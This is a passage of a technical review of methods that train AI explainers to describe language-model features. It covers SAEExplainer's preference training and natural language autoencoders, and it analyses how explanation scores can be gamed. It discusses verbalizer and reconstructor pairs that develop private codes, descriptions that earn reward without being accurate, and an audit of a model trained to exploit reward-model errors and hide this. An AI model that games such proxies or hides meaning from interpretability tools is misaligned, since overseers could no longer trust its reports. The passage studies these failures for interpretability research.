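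The next stage uses features the explainer has not seen. For each one, it writes six descriptions at a high sampling temperature, which makes them differ. A second model writes four texts of 15 to 30 words for each description. Its prompt demands texts that express the exact concept without drifting to neighbouring ones. The description's score is the highest activation that any token in the four texts draws from the feature:

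$$s(e) = \max_{t \in T(e)} a_t$$

where $T(e)$ is the set of texts written from description $e$ and $a_t$ is the feature's highest activation in text $t$. With 5,000 features, one round requires 120,000 texts.

Two filters then remove features that would make poor pairs. The best of the six scores must reach a minimum that depends on the layer, because activation scales differ between layers. The gap between the best and worst scores must also be at least 10% of the best score.

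| Subject model | Layer | Features for warm-up | Features for pairs | Minimum best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 31 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 10 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 50 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 22 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 100 |

The highest-scoring description is the winner. The loser is the best description that scores at least 15% below it. If no description is that far below, the loser is the lowest-scoring one. This fallback applies only when a feature's scores spread by between 10% and 15%, because a wider spread always leaves a description at least 15% below the winner, and features with a narrower spread are filtered out.

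Suppose four candidates score 60, 50, 20 and 0, and the margin is 30% for illustration. The loser must score at most 42, which rules out the 50. Of the remaining two, 20 is higher, so the pair is (60, 20). With the 15% margin that SAEExplainer uses, the limit is 51 and the pair is (60, 50).

Choosing a near miss makes the training signal more specific. A description that scores 0 may be about another subject, and the warmed-up model may already assign it low probability. A near miss tends to share the winner's subject but differ in some detail that affects the activation, so the loss concentrates on that detail. If both descriptions begin with the same words, the probabilities of those words are the same in both terms and cancel, so only the text from the first difference onward affects training.

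The rule's 15% margin is small enough that chance could decide some preferences. Each score is the maximum over four texts, so one lucky sentence could separate a 60 from a 50, and DPO would treat the result as a full preference. Van der Ben and colleagues did not include generation scores in their stability tests, and the SAEExplainer paper does not report how much a description's score changes when the model writes four new texts. The paper's introduction describes the losers as plausible descriptions that fail to activate the feature, but under this rule many losers activate it nearly as strongly as the winner.

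The first filter also limits what the explainer can learn. It removes any feature that none of the explainer's six descriptions activates strongly enough, so the explainer gets no preference pairs for the features it describes worst. DPO can make a good description more likely only if the explainer already writes it sometimes.

After one round of DPO, He and colleagues ran a second, using the improved explainer both to write new candidate explanations and as the new reference model. They reused the same features, except at layer 10 of Gemma-2-27B, where they drew 10,000 new ones. The explainer was already less likely to write the explanations rejected in the first round, so lowering their probability further would have improved it little. The new candidates contain the mistakes it still makes, and the preferred ones are probably better than those from the first round. DPO was also designed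 for pairs sampled from the reference model, as the new ones are. The second round used a lower learning rate and raised $\beta$ to 0.15, which keeps the explainer closer to the reference model.

For the 8- and 9-billion-parameter models, the warm-up and each round of DPO took about an hour on one GPU. Building the pairs took three to four hours per round.

### Results against other descriptions

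He and colleagues tested each explainer on 300 features per layer that it had not trained on. They compared it with Activation Oracles, Neuronpedia's default descriptions, and Neuronpedia descriptions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had written from exemplars. GPT-5.4 mini did the evaluation.

They reported generative accuracy on ten texts per description, along with an input score and an output score. For the input score, a model writes five texts that should activate the feature and five unrelated ones, and the description passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five. The output score tests whether a judge can use the description to tell which of three choices is text generated with the feature amplified, so random guessing would score 33%.

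Each cell gives generative accuracy, input score and output score, in percent.

| Model and layer | Activation Oracles | Neuronpedia default | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 20 | 20.3 / 58.7 / 61.7 | 21.0 / 62.7 / 62.7 | 40.0 / 71.3 / 63.3 | 38.9 / 77.0 / 63.3 | 46.1 / 77.3 / 71.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 31 | 27.0 / 64.7 / 62.7 | 27.8 / 70.3 / 57.3 | 49.4 / 86.3 / 63.0 | 49.3 / 86.3 / 64.0 | 54.5 / 84.3 / 72.3 |
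| Llama-3.1-8B, 15 | 31.2 / 41.7 / 70.7 | 33.9 / 49.0 / 69.3 | 55.7 / 61.3 / 71.7 | 54.5 / 63.3 / 70.0 | 58.4 / 68.0 / 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 25 | 21.8 / 50.7 / 70.0 | 27.9 / 56.0 / 69.0 | 49.7 / 75.0 / 73.3 | 46.7 / 77.3 / 75.7 | 52.3 / 77.7 / 77.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B, 10 | 29.7 / 55.3 / 60.7 | 37.6 / 67.3 / 64.0 | 44.4 / 73.3 / 62.3 | 35.3 / 72.7 / 62.0 | 53.6 / 82.7 / 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B, 22 | 10.2 / 27.0 / 35.3 | 16.2 / 38.3 / 33.0 | 18.8 / 42.0 / 39.3 | 18.6 / 46.7 / 40.0 | 26.6 / 51.0 / 38.3 |

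SAEExplainer has the highest generative accuracy in every row, 2.7 to 9.3 points above the better of the two strong models. It also beats the default descriptions it learned from on all three measures at every layer. This is notable for a model of 8 to 27 billion parameters that is never given an exemplar.

It scores below both Claude and GPT-5 in two cells of the table. On the input score at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, it trails both by 2 points, or six features. On the output score at layer 22 of Gemma-2-27B, it trails them by 1 to 2 points. At that layer every method is within 7 points of guessing, so none of the descriptions gives much information about what the features do to the output.

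He and colleagues also measured average activation on texts that should and should not activate the feature. On texts that should, SAEExplainer's descriptions drew the highest activations at all six layers. On texts that should not, where lower is better, SAEExplainer was beaten by Claude at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B (0.99 against 1.19) and by Activation Oracles and GPT-5 at layer 25 of Llama (0.04 against 0.09). These differences are tiny compared with the activations of about 75 and 9 on texts that should activate the feature.

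SAEExplainer's lead over the strong models is less secure than its lead over the default descriptions. In a significance test at layer 15 of Llama, it beat the default descriptions by 24.5 points in generative accuracy (95% interval 20.2 to 28.8) and GPT-5 by 5.9 points (2.2 to 9.7). But GPT-5 scored 52.5% in this test and 54.5% in the main results, which would make the lead 3.9 points. SAEExplainer's lead over GPT-5 in output score was 6 points, with a p-value of 0.058. The paper reports no test against Claude, which came closer to SAEExplainer than GPT-5 did in generative accuracy at this layer.

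The paper also omits a harder comparison, such as sampling six descriptions from GPT-5, writing texts from each and keeping the best, as Singh and colleagues did with GPT-3. SAEExplainer was trained with activation feedback, while Claude and GPT-5 received none, so the results do not separate the value of training from that of the feedback.

### What each stage adds

To measure what each stage contributed, He and colleagues scored the Llama explainer at layer 15 after the warm-up and after each round of DPO. The first round raised generative accuracy by 26% (presumably percentage points) over the warm-up, the input score by 20.3 points and the output score by 5 points. The second round raised all three again.

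If the table shows the final model, the warmed-up model's input score was below 47.7%, slightly under the 49.0% scored by the descriptions it had imitated. Li and colleagues found that an explainer trained by imitation outscored its references in simulation, but no such gain appeared here. The improvement over Neuronpedia came from the preference training.

The descriptions of one Llama feature show the typical change. After the warm-up, the explainer described the feature as "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the ten texts activated it strongly. After the first round, the description was about shipbuilding and the fates of ship classes, and 8 of 10 texts activated the feature strongly. After the second, the description mentioned the Royal Navy and cancelled ships, and all ten texts did. For a Gemma feature, the explainer first described HTML tags in general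 and then the tag for a table footnote, both with a generative accuracy of 0. It then described the superscript tag, with a generative accuracy of 1.

At layer 12 of Gemma-2-9B, raising the number of candidates per feature from 2 to 6 and then to 10 increased generative accuracy and lowered the output score at each step, while the input score hardly changed. He and colleagues concluded that optimising for the highest activation reduces "broad semantic fidelity", and chose six candidates as a compromise. More candidates mean stronger selection, as with best-of-$k$, so this experiment is a small example of a proxy score improving while a measure of something else gets worse.

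They also compared two ways to divide 15,000 features of Gemma-2-9B. One used 10,000 for the warm-up and the remaining 5,000 in both rounds of DPO. The other used a separate 5,000 for each of the three stages. The first did better on every measure they discuss. Because it also had twice as much warm-up data, the result does not show that reused features are as good as new ones, but it suggests that a good warm-up matters more than new features in the second round.

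### Early, middle and late layers

He and colleagues trained explainers at five depths of Gemma-2-9B, from layer 4 (10% of the way through the model) to layer 37 (90%). Generative accuracy, input score and output score all peaked at 30% and dropped at 50%. Between 70% and 90%, the input score recovered and stayed above 80%, while the output score kept falling, to its lowest at 90%. In Gemma-2-27B, where they tested layers 10, 22 and 34, the drop in the middle was larger.

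The paper doesn't explain the split in late layers, but the training may be part of the reason. Late layers turn what the model has read into a prediction of the next token, so a feature's effect may have less to do with the text that activates it. The warm-up descriptions come from activating texts and the reward depends only on activation, so the explainer isn't directly trained to describe the effect.

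### Tests that resemble the reward

Generative accuracy is close to the score used to select SAEExplainer's training pairs. Both have a model write texts of 15 to 30 words from the description, and both use the feature's highest activation in each text. To separate the two, He et al. used different prompts for training and testing, and the test counts successes over ten texts instead of taking one maximum over four. These precautions guard against overfitting to one prompt. They do not help if the explainer has learned to write descriptions that any text-writing model will turn into texts that activate the feature, for instance by naming the trigger words.

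The input score and the average activations have the same weakness, because they also use texts that a model wrote from the description. The prompt for both tells the model to include words from the description. Averaged over the six layers, SAEExplainer beats the default descriptions by 21 points in generative accuracy, 16 in the input score and 8 in the output score. The measures closest to the reward improved most, although their scales differ and 8 points is a sizeable gain in the output score, where guessing gives 33%.

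The output score is less closely related to the reward because it depends on how the feature affects the model's text. A separate test of whether different features get different descriptions also doesn't use texts that a model generated from the descriptions. In a human test, three annotators each read descriptions of 50 features without knowing which method had produced them. For each feature, they chose which of two texts would activate it. One was a real text that strongly activated the feature, rather than one generated from the description, and the other was similar in meaning but did not activate it.

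| Source of descriptions | Correct choices out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Neuronpedia default | 31.0 |
| Activation Oracles | 31.7 |
| GPT | 37.3 |
| Claude | 40.7 |
| SAEExplainer | 43.7 |

Guessing would give 25 out of 50. The methods rank in nearly the same order as in the generated-text tests, which is good evidence that the gain over the default descriptions is real. The lead over Claude is three features, too few to show which is better.

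No test in the paper measures how much of a feature's activity a description covers. The human test uses high-activation examples, and a description that names only one of a feature's triggers can do well on the generated texts. Such a description would get a lower simulation score on texts from the whole activation range, but He and colleagues did not report one.

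## Training the writer and the reader of descriptions together

The methods described so far trained the explainer using a fixed source of scores. Choi and colleagues finished training a simulator before using it to select descriptions for distillation, and He and colleagues took their scores from the feature itself. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic trained the writer and the reader of descriptions together in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They also used reinforcement learning on the reader's score, where earlier groups had used selected descriptions or preference pairs.

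### The round trip

A natural language autoencoder has two parts. The verbalizer is a full copy of the subject model. Its input is the subject model's internal state at one token, a vector $h$, which takes the place of a word in a fixed prompt, much as a feature's direction does in the vector-reading explainers. It writes a description $z$ of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor is another copy of the subject model, cut off after the layer that $h$ came from. It reads $z$ and produces a vector $R(z)$, and training minimises the squared distance between the two vectors:

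$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\big]$$

Here $V$ is the verbalizer. The researchers scale every state to length 1. If the reconstruction also has length 1, the squared distance equals $2(1 - \cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors, so only direction counts. They report quality as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

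$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

The vector $\bar h$ is the average state. An FVE of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average, and an FVE of 1 means it reproduces the states exactly.

A simulator uses one description to predict one feature's activations, a single number per token, over many texts. The reconstructor instead uses one description to predict the thousands of numbers in the model's state at a single token, and the verbalizer writes a new description for the next token. A description can therefore cover anything in that state, such as the topic, the grammar or the likely next word, and training needs no exemplars or existing descriptions of features. But no description is tested on a second text, where a wrong description of a feature would usually fail.

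Each training step updates both models. The reconstructor takes an ordinary regression step to predict the true states from the sampled descriptions. The verbalizer samples its text, and gradients can't pass through sampling, so it learns by reinforcement learning, with the negative reconstruction error as its reward. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each state and learns from how each one scores relative to the others.

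Training the reconstructor along with the verbalizer creates a feedback loop. Suppose the verbalizer mentions a harbour slightly more often when the text is about a lawsuit. The regression step teaches the reconstructor to associate "harbour" with lawsuits, so the verbalizer gets a higher reward for mentioning a harbour on the next lawsuit text. The two models can converge on this convention even though no harbour appears in any of the texts. With a fixed reconstructor, the verbalizer could exploit only the associations that the reconstructor already had.

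### Keeping the text in English

The loss doesn't require $z$ to be readable or to relate to the meaning of $h$. In some early runs that started from plain copies of the subject model, the text became garbled while the FVE went up.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this with a supervised warm start. They cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 for the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. They then fine-tuned the verbalizer to write these summaries from the states and the reconstructor to produce the states from the summaries. The warm start alone usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

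During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its warm-started version $V_0$. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe it as a KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. Leaving aside a logarithm that the researchers apply to the error, the verbalizer's objective is

$$\max_V \;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V}\big[-\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(V \,\|\, V_0)$$

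This objective has the same form as the one DPO starts from. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps and ended between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

### Whether the descriptions become more informative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained autoencoders for three Claude models and tested them on five tasks where the researchers could tell in advance what a state should contain. Scores rose with FVE for all three, though some gains were small. For example, the Opus 4.6 autoencoder went from 83% to 86% on a classification task. This autoencoder had the lowest FVE of the three but the best results on four of the five tasks, so FVE is a poor guide for comparing autoencoders across models. The researchers also took verbalizers from several points in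 training and turned them into models that answer questions about a state. More reinforcement learning did not reliably improve these models, and the one made from the warm-started verbalizer sometimes did better than those made from later ones.

Writing quality fell steadily during training. The rate of false claims about the input text was substantial and stayed roughly flat. False claims were usually related to the text's subject. For example, given a passage on Korean history, the verbalizer named a historical record that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and a claim that recurred at several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true.

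To check the descriptions for hidden codes, the researchers reworded them, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, and the effect did not grow during training. In a separate test, deleting a single true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a single false one, but the difference was noisy. The researchers call the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims.

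They also used the reconstructor to intervene on Opus 4.6. The model was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" and related words throughout the description to fit "mouse" instead, reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's state. At high enough strength, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and about half of the attempts worked as intended. Replacing the state with the edited reconstruction had no effect.

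In an auditing exercise, AI agents investigated a version of Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit errors in reward models and to hide this. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the root cause without seeing any of the model's training data, while sparse autoencoders did not help. However, the natural language autoencoder was initialized from the misaligned model's weights, so its verbalizer may already have contained information about the reward-model errors. Some of what it wrote may have come from those weights rather than from the state it was describing.

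### Starting from false summaries

The warm start teaches the verbalizer what a description looks like. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 post from the MATS research training programme, tests whether reinforcement learning can correct a bad warm start, using Qwen2.5-7B and Anthropic's released code. Claude wrote the usual warm-start summaries for one run and was instructed to make every statement false for another. Claude Opus 4.8 then split the descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and graded each against its text, with partial credit.

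| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | True claims after warm start | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders reconstruct states almost equally well, but one makes about ten times as many true claims as the other. Reinforcement learning on the reconstruction score also removed nearly two thirds of the truthfulness that the usual warm start had supplied, whereas Anthropic found a flat rate of false claims. The Qwen autoencoder may be worse than the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, for which the post cites 64% of claims about themes and 24% of claims about details as true.

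In the false summaries, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when it invented everything else. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each summary reached an FVE of 0.67. So a few correct words about the last token may account for most of the score, leaving the rest of the description almost unconstrained.

Reinforcement learning removed text that was useless for reconstruction. When every warm-start summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared within the first 100 of 780 training iterations. It was useless because it was the same for every state, and it used up part of the 150-token limit. A false claim that varies with the input can still help the reconstructor, so reinforcement learning may not remove it.

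### Swapping in an outside reader

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested whether the reconstruction score depends on the claims in a description. He changed one claim at a time to a false alternative and measured how far the score dropped. If it dropped by more than a threshold, he counted the claim as grounded, meaning that the reconstruction depends on it. The score is a cosine rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect reconstruction.

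On Anthropic's released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, descriptions scored 0.84, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded. This share ranged from 1.6% to 4.2% depending on the threshold. It is a lower bound because the method is insensitive. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the state only 28% of the time. Rewording a description hardly affected the score, while hiding its content words made the score collapse. Dingeto concludes that the score comes from the description's gist, and that many of its specific facts are not in the state at all.

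He then generated short stories and marketplace scenes by filling slots in a template, so that the truth was known exactly. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, meaning false words that the reconstruction depended on. In one case, the code appeared in a slot whose true content the state could not have contained.

Dingeto exposed the codes by replacing the reconstructor with an independent one that had never seen this verbalizer's output. On the slots with codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims stayed grounded, whereas a reconstructor that was merely weaker would have lost those as well. The overall score fell by 0.17 to 0.38. The natural explanation is that the verbalizer and its original reconstructor shared a rough version of the "harbour" convention, while the outside reader takes "harbour"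 to mean a harbour.

Anthropic's rewording tests detect codes in style and phrasing but could miss codes made of false claims. If a reconstructor has learned to read "harbour" as "lawsuit", it would read a French translation the same way, because the translation is still about a harbour. Detecting such a code requires a different reader. Dingeto's codes appeared in small template worlds, though, and he attributes the failure of the released Qwen autoencoder to gist rather than to a code.

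Dingeto tried to repair the verbalizer's training by rewarding it for grounded clauses, once by selecting samples and once by reinforcement learning. Both methods raised the reward, but he found no improvement when he separately audited individual claims. The verbalizer had merged and restructured its sentences, which changed what the metric counted.

Training the subject model itself did work. This training let a simple linear readout recover chosen content from the model's states. In the template worlds, new verbalizers then stated that content almost perfectly, with no codes. In Pythia-160M, a small real language model, 44% of the context words that the verbalizer stated were true, compared with 6% without the extra training. The method covers only content chosen in advance, and applying it to a finished model requires training that model further.

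### Identifying a state without describing it

A false description can score well even without a private code. Two papers from October 2026 argue that a description in plain English can pick out the right state and still be wrong about it.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured this on a released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder with 40 chatbot conversations. The study treated the verbalizer's description of a state as the true one, passed it and its competitors through the reconstructor, and checked which result was closest to the actual state. The true description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of eight other conversations. It won 60.2% of comparisons against versions of itself with a single claim changed, with a standard error of 6.7 points over 35 conversations. The 95% interval for that second result, 47% to 73%, includes chance.

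In one conversation, the only change was from "trademark" to "copyright". Such changes go unnoticed because the reconstruction is already about 22 degrees away from the true state. The last column gives the average angles as the squared error that training minimises.

| Text given to the reconstructor | Added angle | Approximate squared error |
|---|---|---|
| The verbalizer's own description | – | 0.146 |
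| The same with one claim changed | 0.06° | 0.146 |
| A light paraphrase, every claim kept | 1.78° | 0.170 |
| The description of another conversation | 23.86° | 0.607 |

The error is higher for a true description in different words than for a false one in nearly the same words, so training a verbalizer on this error barely favors "trademark".

Denamganaï also tested for private conventions. He had expected to find them, but when an outside model reworded the descriptions, the median loss was only 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's description. Shuffling the words gave a loss of 15.2%. The rewordings, like Anthropic's, keep every claim, so the test doesn't rule out codes of Dingeto's kind.

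The 60.2% result has a weakness, which Denamganaï partly acknowledges. He assumes that the verbalizer's original description is true and checks only that the replacement claim is absent from the conversation. But many of the original claims may also have been false, since the Qwen autoencoder in the MATS post made few true claims. Replacing one false claim with another should give a result near 50% even if the reconstructor could perfectly tell true claims from false ones. The experiment would then be weaker evidence about the reconstructor, but the descriptions would still be unreliable.

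Šekrst and Geld make the argument with a hypothetical example instead of an experiment. In their example, a state is described as being active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first half of the description is enough to locate the state. If the second half adds nothing to the reconstruction, the score is the same whether that half is true, false or missing. If it does change the reconstruction, the score rises when the vector moves closer to the target, whether or not the second half is right about what the state does.

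The rabbit experiment looks like an answer to this, since changing the description changed the model's rhyme. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edited word picks out a different region of the space of states, and that the evidence for what the state does came from steering the model, not from the reconstruction score. They take the claim-deletion test as a sign that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the subject, because deleting false claims related to the text affected the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the test doesn't show whether the same holds for claims about the model's reasoning.

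Their argument works best against claims about purpose. It is weaker against claims about content, because the content of a state affects its direction and the reconstructor needs it. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted the states of single words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and gave the result to the verbalizers of four open models. At the position of the word, 80 to 87% of the descriptions named the expected fourth word, and almost none named the subtracted one. The verbalizers must therefore be getting a good deal of their information from the vector. But naming a word is an easy test, and it doesn't show what a state does in the model.

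### What this means for simulators

The two-stage simulator of Choi and colleagues was already a step towards joint training. If a team kept retraining the simulator on the explainer's latest top-scoring descriptions, the two models could develop shared conventions, as a verbalizer and reconstructor can.

Only an independent simulator can detect private codes, and Dingeto's simulator swap shows how to interpret the result. A lower score under the second simulator is not enough to show a private code, because that simulator may just be worse. The comparison also needs descriptions written without the first simulator, whose scores should drop only if the second simulator is weaker. The human expert's descriptions from 2024 came close to this, though they were revised against the first simulator. They lost about the same share of their score as the automated ones, which is mild evidence against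 a private code.

An independent reader does not solve the "trademark" problem, because any reader that ignores small differences in wording will treat "trademark" and "copyright" as the same description. Simulation scoring has an advantage over reconstruction here. If a feature is active on "trademark" and its description says "copyright", a simulator will put its high values on the wrong tokens in any text that contains both words, and the correlation will fall. But if the evaluation set consists of the feature's strongest activations and a few random excerpts, "copyright" may never appear apart from "trademark", and the wrong description could score nearly as well as the right one.

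## Descriptions that score well without being accurate

As the "copyright" example shows, a simulation score can only count mistakes that the simulator makes on the evaluation texts. An explainer trained on the score learns whatever raises it on those texts, and without any intention to cheat, it can learn habits that make its descriptions worse. It may write too broadly, hedge between possibilities, list trigger words, or use words in a sense that only the simulator shares.

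### Descriptions that are too broad

One EleutherAI feature activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a sample of 100 tokens contains five activations, three after "don't" and two after "won't", that every activation equals 1, and that the simulator follows the description exactly. The scores then depend on whether the sample contains "stop" in other contexts.

| Description | No other "stop" in the sample | Five other uses of "stop" |
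|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| the word "stop" | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.77 | 0.77 |

For yes-or-no values the correlation formula simplifies. Let $N$ be the number of tokens, $n_a$ the number that are active, $n_s$ the number the simulator marks, and $n_{as}$ the number that are both. For the broad description with five other uses,

$$r = \frac{N n_{as} - n_a n_s}{\sqrt{n_a(N-n_a)\,n_s(N-n_s)}} = \frac{100\cdot 5 - 5\cdot 10}{\sqrt{5\cdot 95\cdot 10\cdot 90}} \approx 0.69$$

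When activations are rare, this comes close to $\sqrt{\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}$. Precision is the share of the simulator's marked tokens that are active, and recall is the share of active tokens that it marks. Precision and recall enter the formula symmetrically, so the correlation itself does not favour broad descriptions.

Which description scores higher depends on the texts used for scoring. EleutherAI describes simulation scoring as biased toward recall, and the first column of the table shows why. Even if scoring uses only activating texts, the narrow description loses points because it misses "won't stop". The broad description loses points only if someone adds texts where "stop" appears but the feature doesn't activate.

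Random excerpts seldom supply such texts. Suppose a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", that "stop" makes up one token in 10,000, and that one use in ten follows either word. Over the whole corpus, the description "the word *stop*" has a precision of 10% and scores about 0.32. Choi and colleagues used 20 top excerpts and 5 random ones. The random excerpts contain about 325 tokens of ordinary text, so there is about a 3% chance that they include a "stop" that doesn't follow "don't" or "won't". If they don't, the description scores 1.0, leaving aside any such uses in the top excerpts. If one does appear, it adds one false positive to 20 or more correct predictions, and the score drops only to about 0.98.

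Training on such scores doesn't teach an explainer to include the second half of the accurate description. "The word *stop*" and "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*" score about the same, so small simulator errors determine which one enters the training set. The shorter description may even score slightly higher, since it is easier to simulate.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests the scores themselves for this problem. It starts with six images (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a made-up neuron that activates on pets. It scores four descriptions of the neuron by recall, precision and intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of images that both activate the neuron and fit the description, divided by the number that do either. The last column of the table adds the correlation for the same images.

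| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | undefined |

"Pet" and "animal" have the same recall, and "pet", "dog" and "cat" have the same precision. "Pet" has the highest IoU. The correlation for "animal" is undefined because that description fits all six images, so its predictions are all the same.

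Oikarinen and colleagues generalised the example into two tests. The Missing Labels Test deletes a random half of the correct labels for a neuron's concept, which imitates a description that is too specific. The Extra Labels Test imitates a description that is too general. A usable measure should give a lower score in both cases. They ran the tests on 18 measures, using neurons and linear probes (simple classifiers that detect a concept from a model's internal state) from vision and language models. Only five measures passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision–recall curve.

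The correlation passed, but the same correlation on a mixture of top-activating and random texts failed. Oikarinen and colleagues classify the scoring of Bills and colleagues as using that mixture, which Choi and colleagues also adopted. This measured result agrees with the arithmetic above. But the labels were damaged artificially, so the result doesn't show how often a real explainer's description scores well despite being too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues also treat passing as necessary but not sufficient.

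The mean activation difference, which is the average activation on texts that fit the description minus the average on texts that don't, also failed. In the "stop" example with five other uses, it gives 1.0 to the accurate description, 0.5 to the broad one and 0.98 to the narrow one, so omitting "won't" barely lowers the score. The gap between high- and low-activation texts that He and colleagues report for SAEExplainer has the same form. A description can also pass their input score with only one activating text out of five, if the unrelated texts average zero. If a tenth of the texts written from "the word *stop*" contain "don't stop" or "won't stop", the broad description passes 41% of the time.

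Hard negatives can correct the score with fewer excerpts than random text. These are texts chosen because they resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature, such as sentences about bus stops. In the illustration, adding twenty of them, with one "stop" each, would lower the broad description's score to about 0.7. Scoring on more random text would also help, but it would take about 154 excerpts on average to find one "stop", and many times that to change the score much.

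Hard negatives are difficult to find. EleutherAI tried taking them from a feature's neighbours, the features with the most similar directions. Large autoencoders often split one concept into several specific features, so texts that activate a neighbour tend to be near misses. But these texts can activate the original feature too, in which case they aren't negatives. EleutherAI's approach did not fully account for this, so it left the results in an appendix. It also considered asking a model to write counterexamples, but found that models are not good at writing text that almost contains a concept. It expects the problem to get worse as autoencoders grow, because their features become rarer and more specific.

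Choi and colleagues reached a similar view from using their database. In pilot experiments, they found that steering a model (changing its activations to alter its behaviour) benefits from knowing the related contexts in which a neuron is *not* relevant, and they called for a score based on precision. They also saw neurons whose descriptions were about the Bible become active on unrelated texts. You can't tell from a description alone whether the neuron is polysemantic or the description is wrong about the lower activations.

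### Hedged and vague descriptions

Suppose a feature's exemplars highlight "Jordan", "Chad" and "Georgia". The feature might respond to countries or to first names, and the explainer can't tell which. The explainer can choose one reading or cover both by writing "names of countries or first names".

Suppose the sample again has 100 tokens, including five countries that activate the feature and five first names that don't. A description that names only countries scores 1.0 and one that names only first names scores −0.05, so choosing between them by coin flip averages 0.47. A description that hedges by naming both scores 0.69. If the sample contains no first names, the hedge scores 1.0 and the coin flip averages about 0.5.

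The advantage of hedging grows with the number of possible readings. With $m$ readings that are equally likely and equally common in the texts, the hedge scores about $1/\sqrt{m}$ and a guess averages about $1/m$. For four readings on the same 100 tokens, the exact values are 0.46 for the hedge and 0.21 for the guess. Given a hedged description, the simulator may predict 5 out of 10 for each candidate word instead of 10, but this doesn't lower the score because correlation ignores scale.

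An explainer rewarded for its average score would therefore learn to hedge whenever it is unsure. Best-of-$k$ selection instead favors specific guesses. If half of the explainer's descriptions commit to countries and half to first names, the chance that five samples are all wrong is 1 in 32, and a correct guess scores higher than the hedge. Distillation on the winning descriptions then teaches the explainer to commit. This is fine if someone will sample several descriptions and score them again, but a reader who takes only one gets a confident guess that may be wrong half the time.

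SAEExplainer's training score penalizes hedges less, because it takes the highest activation over four generated texts. If each text follows one of two readings at random, at least one text follows the right reading 94% of the time. With four readings, the figure is still 68%. A single text can also fit both readings by mentioning a country and a first name together. Generative accuracy, the share of ten texts that activate the feature strongly, is stricter. It would give about 50% and 25%, so it catches some hedges that the training score misses. These figures are calculated from invented cases, and none of the groups training explainers has measured how often their models hedge.

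A hedge is also hard to recognise by reading it. "Names of countries or first names" could be a hedge about a neuron that responds to only one of these, but it is an accurate description of a polysemantic neuron that responds to both. Distinguishing the two cases requires testing the neuron on texts that contain one kind of name without the other.

Vague categories earn partial credit in a similar way. If five of 25 nouns in the sample activate a feature, the description "nouns" scores 0.40, though a reader learns almost nothing from it. But the simulator has to be able to recognise the category. For neuron L31/N8883, which responds to the letters "ab", the description "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01. A simulator can't tell from that phrase which tokens should get high values. Correlation scoring gives descriptions this vague low scores,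 unless a fine-tuned simulator has learned what the explainer usually means by them.

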